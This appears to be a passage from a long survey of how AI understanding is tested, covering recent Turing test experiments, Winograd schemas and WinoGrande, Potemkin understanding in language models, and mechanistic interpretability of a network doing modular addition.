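The effect of the prompt is the easiest to isolate because the same models played with both prompts against interrogators from the same groups. The persona raised GPT-4.5's share by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. The choice of model mattered less, as GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by 17 points when both had the persona and did no better when neither had it.

Undergraduate interrogators were harder to fool than Prolific workers whichever machine they faced, and LLaMa with the persona did 19 points worse against the undergraduates. The undergraduates may have had an advantage because the human witnesses were fellow students who knew the same local slang and lunch spots. The prompts also differed slightly between the two groups, so the interrogators may not account for all of the difference.

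It is unclear whether a pass that depends on the prompt should be credited to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen point out that every machine needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. But they had chosen this persona because it did best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, so their figures show what a well-chosen prompt can achieve, not what an average one would. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could appear human but were less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

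The effect of time is harder to establish. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit and also ran the game with a man imitating a woman, as a benchmark. Only one participant failed to identify the language model, GPT-4, and the researchers concluded that recent claims about such models were extravagant. The choice of model may explain much of this result, because GPT-4 is older than any model that passed in San Diego. Interrogators there identified its successor, GPT-4o, in 79 per cent of five-minute games when it had the minimal prompt.

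Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly in a third experiment, in which every game lasted 15 minutes and nobody could stop early. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before. When the models had the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in 17 per cent.

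LLaMa is the only language model that played at both lengths. Its share among Prolific workers fell from 65 to 56 per cent, while ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. We would expect both drops if more time helps interrogators, but with this many games either could easily be chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this isn't evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed along with the time limit. The experiment does show that 15 minutes was not enough for ordinary interrogators to pick out the human reliably.

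A Finnish experiment is relevant to both the prompt and the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human participants and asked it to write a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. They used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

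The model passed the test. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and three didn't count because the judge was too unsure. Judges did especially badly when they relied on linguistic cues, and those verdicts were wrong more often than right. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. A newer model could apparently identify what would make it appear human, at least when someone asked it to do so as a separate step.

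These games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. But the judges each asked an average of only about five questions while also answering another judge's questions, so they saw less conversation than the interrogators in the 15-minute games. The sample is also small, and 36 verdicts split this way don't rule out that such judges would be right about two times in three in the long run.

### Evidence that interrogators miss

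Interrogators may fail to tell a machine from a person because its replies contain nothing that would give it away, or because they contain plenty of clues that the interrogators don't use. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these two cases.

The researchers took answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story involving something like irony or deception and explain what a character meant. Each judge saw one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to identify either the human answer or the AI answer. The researchers used only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the source by spotting a mistake. More than 3,800 people made one judgement each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged answers from their own model generation.

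The researchers scored the judges by sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a judge tells two things apart, whatever habits the judge has in answering. Someone who always chooses the first answer will be right half the time without telling anything apart. To calculate d′, the researchers took the rate at which judges said "first" when the target really was first (H) and the rate at which they said "first" when it was second (F). They converted each rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracted:

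d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A judge who always says "first" has equal rates and scores 0. One who says "first" 69 per cent of the time when that is right and 31 per cent of the time when it is wrong scores about 1. A negative score means the judge tends to get the answer backwards.

| Judges and the answers they judged | d′ when looking for the AI answer | d′ when looking for the human answer |
|---|---|---|
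| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People did better than chance throughout, but only barely when asked to pick the human answer from pairs with one human and one GPT-5 answer. They did better on the same pairs when asked to pick the AI answer. The wording of the question can therefore affect how well a machine does, and in most versions of the Turing test, people are asked to identify the human.

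GPT-5 had far less trouble with these pairs, and so did a simple statistical classifier, which identified the source correctly in 92.5 per cent of cases using 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The text contained enough evidence to identify the source, but people used it poorly. Many still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5, whose answers stood out for dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. As a judge, GPT-5 used the right features, though its explanations of how it used them were only partly accurate.

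Zhao's judges compared finished pieces of writing and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Nobody had told the models to imitate a person, and a persona prompt might remove the clues that gave GPT-5 away. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from real conversations. The researchers gave machines 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games in San Diego and asked them to pick the human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89.4 per cent.

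Giving witnesses the persona prompt lowered Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent and the human interrogators' from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero's accuracy held steady, so the transcripts still contained usable evidence. But it did badly on ELIZA, which Claude identified every time, and Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. The best judges were also newer than the models they judged and may have learnt from text those models produced.

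Other AI judges have done much worse. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. A machine's score therefore depends heavily on who or what is judging it, and a machine can pass before human judges even when its writing differs from a person's in large, measurable ways.

### What a pass measures

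Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They also think the test now measures intelligence less than humanlikeness, or more precisely, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, so it did better than the real people it was paired with. Strictly speaking, this means the interrogators did not find the two witnesses indistinguishable, since anyone who reversed their verdicts would identify the machine 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also beat others at this game, because they happen to fit the interrogator's expectations better. That is a fair defence of calling the result a success at imitation, but it implies that the score may change as people's expectations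 change, even if the model stays the same.

Substitutability also depends on what the machine has to replace. The models that passed replaced strangers in short typed conversations. *Human or Machine?* (Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,968 judgements of nine systems in spoken conversation, and none of the systems passed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

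Imitating a particular person is harder still. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it talk to that researcher's friends and colleagues. Interrogators preferred the system to a human friend impersonating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, but picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment leaves open whether the system could replace someone among people who know them.

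The evidence is much stronger for short typed exchanges between strangers, and the experiments may understate how easily a model can pass for a person. The interrogators in San Diego knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, and they could compare it with a human on the same screen. Someone who gets a message from a stranger online usually has neither advantage.

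## Winograd schemas as a test of understanding language

In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on Winograd schemas. The persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test in San Diego would not help it pass this one.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) object that the Turing test forces a machine to invent a false identity, since it has to answer questions like "How tall are you?" They also think free conversation makes evasion too easy. The transcripts of the Loebner contests are full of puns, jokes and emotional outbursts but contain few direct answers, and two judges can read the same transcript and disagree. They propose instead a multiple-choice reading test that anyone with the answer key can mark.

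### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. Grammar allows "it" to mean either the trophy or the suitcase, but readers choose the trophy, usually without noticing the ambiguity. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. The word that changes the answer is called the special word, and the two sentences together make a Winograd schema. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence.

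A contestant sees only one half of each schema, chosen at random, which protects the test against many shortcuts. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets the "small" sentence right and the "big" one wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing. The same is true of any clue that both halves share. To beat 50 per cent, a program must respond to the special word. A fact about the world seems to link "big" to the trophy: a thing doesn't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

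The designers set further conditions. People must find both halves easy. The special word must not settle the answer by itself, which rules out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. Word association should not be enough either. One sentence described a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" are too closely associated, so the designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema that met this last condition "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical search of a large body of text would reveal the answer.

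Levesque and colleagues reasoned that people answer these questions by using what they know about things such as sizes and motives, and that a machine would very probably have to do the same. Like Turing, they claimed only that a machine that passed would be behaving in a way that people would say shows thinking in a person, though they considered claiming that it would really be thinking. They did not ban statistical methods, but they thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could reverse the answer about the councillors.

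Good schemas were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history written partly by the test's creators, reports that Ernest Davis wrote about three an hour. He gave up on "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because "foolish mistake" is much more common than "foolish book". The collection that became the standard has only 273 sentences.

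### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only contest took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that four teams entered six systems. The first round consisted of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, most of them adapted from published texts, because these are easier to collect than schemas. The best system scored 58 per cent, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input. Because some problems had more than two possible answers, guessing would have scored about 44 per cent on the larger pool they came from, according to *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016). The human volunteers in those tests agreed with the intended answers 91 per cent of the time. No system came near the 90 per cent needed to win, so the organisers never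 used the schemas prepared for the second round.

Language models then improved results on the schemas within about three years. In the basic method, a program replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and picks the sentence to which the model assigns a higher probability. Some researchers also trained their models further on similar pronoun problems.

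| System | Year | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 14 language models combined | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3% |

People score about 92 to 96 per cent in most studies.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) designed WinoGrande, which produced the jump to 90 per cent, to be a harder test. They suspected that models were exploiting patterns that the schema writers had put in by accident. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 new questions, kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear, and then filtered those by machine.

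The filter used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions and had them predict the answers to the others from those numbers alone. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the researchers assumed that the answer could be guessed from a superficial pattern. The filter removed up to 500 such questions at a time, then repeated the process on the rest. In one pair it removed, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The answers can be guessed by matching the pleasant word with the thing he loved and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignored.

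The filter left 12,282 questions. People got 94 per cent of them right. RoBERTa got 79.1 per cent right, even after training on nearly 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the words around the gap did no better than chance. By 2021 a larger model had reached 91 per cent.

The filter also weakened the test, because it often removed one half of a pair and left the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted 56 per cent of the remaining questions as having no twin, which left those questions without the main safeguard of the original design. They also found questions whose wording contains the answer, such as one in which the solver must decide whether square tablecloths won't cover round tables because the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

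### Cues and leaked sentences

The original schemas had faults too. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) found in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs, not trees. The largest GPT-2 model they tested got 91.9 per cent of those 37 sentences right and 65.7 per cent of the rest. The easy sentences raised its overall score by only about 3.5 points because there were so few of them.

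The associative schemas mattered even less for the better models. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 89.7 per cent on the original schemas and 89.5 per cent without the associative ones. When they gave credit only if the model got both halves of a schema right, its score fell to 79.4 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent on this measure.

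The 272 test sentences form 136 pairs. The model gave 28 wrong answers and failed 28 pairs, so it never got both halves of a pair wrong. In each failed pair, it must have chosen the same candidate twice, as if the special word made no difference. In the other 108 pairs, it changed its answer correctly, which a program relying only on clues common to both halves could not do.

Elazar and colleagues looked for subtler cues by deleting both candidates from the text, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still chose the right candidate 60.7 per cent of the time. They took this as evidence of cues that have nothing to do with common sense. Such cues probably explain some of the model's success, but a person choosing between "trophy" and "suitcase" might also do better than chance on that fragment, since suitcases are containers.

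The questions might also have appeared in a model's training data, since the schemas had been on the web for years. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) reports that text used to train RoBERTa contained sentences resembling 252 of the 273 schemas. RoBERTa got 91.7 per cent of those right and 85.7 per cent of the other 21, though in a group that small a single answer changes the score by nearly five percentage points. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports possible overlap for 45 per cent of the Winograd questions, and performance 2.6 per cent lower on the questions with no detected overlap.

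Exact copies of the test sentences did not help models much. Emami and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because a copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" leaves "he" as ambiguous as before. A sentence in which Tom can't lift Melissa because "she" was so heavy is more useful, because "she" shows that the heavy person is the one being lifted. But a model that applies this to the man and his son has generalised from an example, so its success is hard to dismiss as cheating.

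### Bad questions, a bad inference or real knowledge

Faulty questions therefore explain part of the models' success, but nowhere near all of the rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues think the bigger problem was inferring that a machine that passes the test has common sense. They had assumed that because people use common-sense knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so as well, an assumption they now call a mistake.

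In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis to warn that engineers would find clever ways to win "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The same year the language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could work out how to do it. Vid Kocijan, who built the first system that did much better than chance, was a graduate student at the time.

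Even a perfect score would be evidence of only a small part of common sense, a problem known as construct under-representation. Only one of the original schemas involves reasoning about what people know of one another's beliefs, and hardly any involve practical crafts such as knitting. A model might also be able to use a fact about containers to interpret a pronoun but not to plan how to pack a van. Kocijan and colleagues point to collections that test for both an answer and the reason behind it. In 2022, models that chose the right candidate often failed to pick the right explanation. The schemas' designers had considered requiring explanations but decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark them.

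The models may still have learnt some of the relevant knowledge. Elazar and colleagues argued that their apparent common sense came mostly from training on thousands of schemas. They tested models without that training by naming the right candidate and hiding the special word, so that a model had to decide whether the trophy was too "large" or too "small". On WinoGrande, even the best model got 20.8 per cent of pairs right, which is below chance, and the paper's abstract describes the models as performing randomly. But the same model got 57.6 per cent of pairs right on the original schemas, more than twice the chance rate.

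Later models' scores are harder to explain in this way. GPT-3 had no special training on schemas, yet it scored 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande, close to RoBERTa's score after training on tens of thousands of questions. GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent after seeing only a few examples. There is also some evidence that the knowledge carries over to other tasks. After Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, it scored 84.4 per cent on a test that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, without any training on that test. They warn, however, that the two tests may share some accidental patterns.

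Most plausibly, the models did learn many of the facts behind the schemas, and the designers were wrong to treat knowledge of those facts as a sign of general common sense. A child who knows why the trophy won't fit in the suitcase can usually pack a bag too, but nobody had checked whether the two abilities also go together in a machine.

A more recent study, *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), suggests that even the narrower ability may be unreliable in models. The researchers reworded WinoGrande questions so that the gap came at the end of the sentence, and every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for instance, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Memorisation explained very little of the difference. But the rewording also changed the scoring, which may account for part of the drop. For the original sentences, the researchers compared how probable the words after the gap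 were with each candidate filled in. For the new ones, they compared how probable the candidates themselves were. Scoring can matter a great deal, since Gemma 2 27B got 66 per cent on the original questions in this study and 83.7 per cent in its developer's own report.

Researchers can no longer learn much about the strongest models from WinoGrande. GPT-4, now several generations old, already scored within seven points of humans. Gevers and colleagues also discarded 82 of the 1,267 questions in the set they used, for faults such as bad grammar or answers that can be guessed from word association. Faulty questions are common in other benchmarks too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found wrong answer keys throughout popular benchmarks. When they cleaned up questions from fifteen of them, the leading models of the time still failed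 some primary-school arithmetic problems. Errors in the original benchmarks had helped to hide these failures.

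## Whether models can use the concepts they define

The designers of the Winograd test assumed that an ability that accompanies common sense in people would also accompany it in machines. Researchers who give language models school or professional exams make a similar assumption. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out what that assumption requires and tested whether seven models met that requirement. The models could define nearly every concept in the study but often failed to apply it. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

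### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test someone's understanding of a subject with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

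To make this precise, they take the set X of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives 1 to every string it treats as valid and 0 to every other. There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal subset of X such that, for every f in F_h,

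if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A keystone set is a minimal group of questions that a person can answer all correctly only by understanding the concept. The definition does not cover interpretations that no person would hold. A model with such an interpretation might answer every question in the set correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which is the formal meaning of Potemkin understanding.

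The paper's abstract says that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The definitions imply a weaker condition, under which an exam is valid even for models with very strange misunderstandings, as long as each one causes at least one wrong answer on the exam. To show that an exam is invalid for models, researchers therefore have to show that models pass it and then fail elsewhere, as the experiment tried to do.

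### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; nine ideas from game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers accepted 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions. The models then had three kinds of task:

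- Classifying: deciding whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and the examples of biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- Generating: writing a new example under extra constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing an example so that it did, or did not, fit the concept.

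The Potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong, given that it defined the concept correctly. A model that guesses will get half the classifying questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying. On that task, a rate of 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing. They did not rescale the error rates for the other two tasks.

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
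|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall rate of 0.55 for classifying is double the actual error rate, so the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. A critique on the web forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. That objection is reasonable for the classifying column, but the critique also halves the columns for generating and editing, which were not doubled. It therefore gives an error rate of 20 per cent for those two tasks, when the real rate was 40 per cent.

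In one example from the paper, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and the third began "Lies a lonely cat, sitting". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

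GPT-4o could state the rule and could tell that the two words don't rhyme. It failed to apply both when it had to choose a word, so it is odd to describe the concept as simply missing. The same is true of a geometry example, in which GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then proposed a side of 4 to go with sides of 7 and 2, even though 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

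### When a model marks its own answers

The second procedure needs no human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes and answers five related questions, then marks its own answers in separate queries. It also writes and marks a subtly wrong version of each answer, because a model that marked everything correct would otherwise look consistent. The model fails each time it marks one of its original answers wrong or one of the altered versions right.

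In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This answer was correct, because their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but Claude marked it wrong.

When the mark and the answer conflict, the model must have made a mistake in one of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. The average across nine models, including two that were not in the first experiment, was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so the models' marks conflicted with their answers in 31 per cent of cases.

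However, it is a lower bound on mistakes, and some mistakes have little to do with understanding. Claude may have miscounted the generations. A badly worded question or an overly strict marker can also produce a conflict. Ejaz (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found that most models caught falsified definitions but also rejected many correct ones. A model that does this would reject some of its own good answers.

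The researchers also ran a simpler check for incoherence. A model wrote an example or a non-example of one of the 32 concepts and later had to say which it was. The models contradicted themselves in 11 per cent of cases. Models that did badly on this check did not tend to do badly on the automated procedure, though they should have if both measured understanding. Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o were by far the least coherent, but their automated rates were among the three lowest. Across the nine models, the two scores correlate at about −.5. The sample is small and the two checks used different material, but this is far from the agreement between methods that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

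### People who know the definition

Mancoridis and colleagues argued from selected examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the models made, but they did not test people on the same tasks. The LessWrong critique objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot use.

Research on mathematics teaching supports the objection. Researchers in that field distinguish a concept definition (the words that specify a concept) from a concept image (the pictures, examples and associations a person connects with it). Viirman, Attorps and Tossavainen (2010), in *Different views*, cite several studies in which students defined the concept of a mathematical function one way and used it another way.

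Alcock and Simpson (2009), in *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification*, tested 187 first-year mathematics students at a high-ranking British university. The students saw definitions of "increasing" and "decreasing" sequences and classified ten sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither. A sequence is increasing if no term is smaller than the one before, and decreasing if no term is larger. A constant sequence such as 3, 3, 3 is therefore both, while 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is neither. Only 54 students classified all ten correctly.

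The students got 21 per cent of the classifications wrong. Guessing among four options would get 75 per cent wrong, so adjusting for chance, much as the Potemkin paper does, gives a rate of about 0.29, compared with 0.55 for the models. The comparison is very loose because Alcock and Simpson chose several sequences that conflict with intuition, and the students were reading the definitions, not recalling them. But the students' errors do show that a correct definition is not a safe keystone even for able students.

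The same results support the other half of the argument, that people's misunderstandings follow patterns. Of the 187 students, 142 gave one of seven patterns of answers, one of which was fully correct. For example, some students got everything right except the constant sequence, and others swapped "both" and "neither". Two of the ten sequences, the constant one and 0, 1, 0, 1, would have been enough to expose all six common wrong patterns, so for most of these students that pair is nearly a keystone set.

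Students can also struggle to apply definitions of unfamiliar terms. In *Surprises from mathematics education research*, Asghari (2026) recounts how the mathematician Michael Ward lost a bet with a colleague that students would have less trouble with definitions in abstract algebra, where words such as "coset" have few everyday associations. Eight students had the written definitions in front of them throughout, and some still replaced a new operation with a familiar one, such as multiplying out brackets.

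Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also tried requiring up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, which only modestly improved performance on later questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

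### A missing concept or a failed skill

The models' failures varied widely by subject. In the generating task, the average Potemkin rate was about 0.71 for game theory and 0.16 for psychological biases. The game theory prompts could require a payoff table with no repeated numbers, or one with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model might know what Pareto optimality is and still lose track of the numbers. One constraint, requiring a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players, is impossible if taken literally, because both players in a symmetric game have the same payoffs in a different arrangement. That affects at most one of the nine games each model had to write. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing responses, so it largely determined the editing results too.

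For classifying, the order was reversed, and the models did worst on psychological biases. The researchers counted an answer as correct there if it matched the majority view of three psychologists on whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism. A model can disagree with that view without misunderstanding the bias. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a rate of 0.18 on game theory, where it could work out the answer, and 0.82 on the biases.

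Researchers can learn more about why a model fails by giving it information it might lack. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, holds the required knowledge fixed while making it harder to apply. When eight models received the relevant knowledge, seven scored at least 83 per cent at the middle level of difficulty. At the highest level, accuracy ranged from 63 to 94 per cent, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised it by a further 3 to 15 points. Many of the failures on harder questions therefore came from not applying knowledge that was already in the prompt.

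*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a wider gap in reasoning about other people's minds. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required applying this information. Extra help in the prompt and further training each recovered some of the loss, though the training may have added knowledge the model lacked.

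Reasoning can also help. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared models' ability to judge whether an answer was acceptable with their ability to list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus were better at judging than at listing. Reasoning closed the gap on tasks where a model could follow a rule step by step.

Models can also use a concept better than they explain it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models showed more knowledge of grammar implicitly than when asked about it explicitly, mainly in languages with plenty of data. Stating a rule and following it seem to be partly separate abilities, as they are in people who speak a language well but can't explain its grammar. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes this separation to the architecture of language models. Models'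 answers alone can't establish that, but research on competing mechanisms inside models offers more direct evidence on the cause.

The rates in the table describe models released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer studies test related abilities but don't repeat the experiment. They suggest that the gap has narrowed considerably in the strongest models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in people's actual circumstances. Every model scored higher for comprehending a situation than for reasoning about what the situation allowed a person to do. Scores dropped by 24 per cent on average, but by only 5 per cent for GPT-6.1-sol.

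### Whether human exams transfer to machines

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model scoring 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on other questions of the same kind. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model would do different tasks, such as treating a patient or advising a client, because the evidence that exam scores predict this comes from people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers validate psychological tests on samples that should represent the people who will take them, and language models are not in those samples.

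*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls for researchers to check for measurement invariance before comparing scores across groups. A test has measurement invariance if its questions measure the same thing in each group, so that two test-takers with the same level of an attribute are equally likely to give any particular answer, regardless of group. The paper shows that a personality questionnaire fails this check when language models take it, and argues for tests designed specifically for AI.

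This argument would still hold if newer models had Potemkin rates of zero. It also doesn't rule out testing models with human exams, provided someone checks what the scores predict. Reid and Vempala partly did this in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, where they proposed a scale of understanding of algorithms and validated it on students before applying it to language models. For a medical exam, the missing check would be to give many models both the exam and a varied set of clinical tasks, and see whether exam scores predict performance on those tasks as well as they do for doctors.

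## Internal mechanisms as evidence of understanding

When GPT-4o tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", researchers couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it lacked part of the concept of a rhyme scheme or had all of it and failed to use it. Block's lookup table is a reason to ask how a system produces its answers. This is hard to find out about a person, but researchers can read every number inside a neural network, change some of them and run the network again. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers what procedure a network follows. Some philosophers now propose treating its findings as evidence of understanding.

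### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Their numbers ran from 0 to 112 before wrapping around, which gives only 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these and kept the rest as a test.

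The network first memorised the training questions, soon getting all of them right but doing badly on questions it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The jump ruled out pure memorisation but didn't show what the network was doing instead.

The network uses trigonometry to add numbers modulo 113. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is the number of times the full set of numbers winds round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. With *k* = 1, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. These add up to 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle, the network never has to subtract 113.

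In practice the network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with standard identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer *c*. Leaving aside differences in how much weight each circle gets, the score is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It needs several circles because any single circle gives some answers nearly equal scores. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71.

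| Circle | 13 (correct) | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| k = 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| k = 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| k = 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| k = 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
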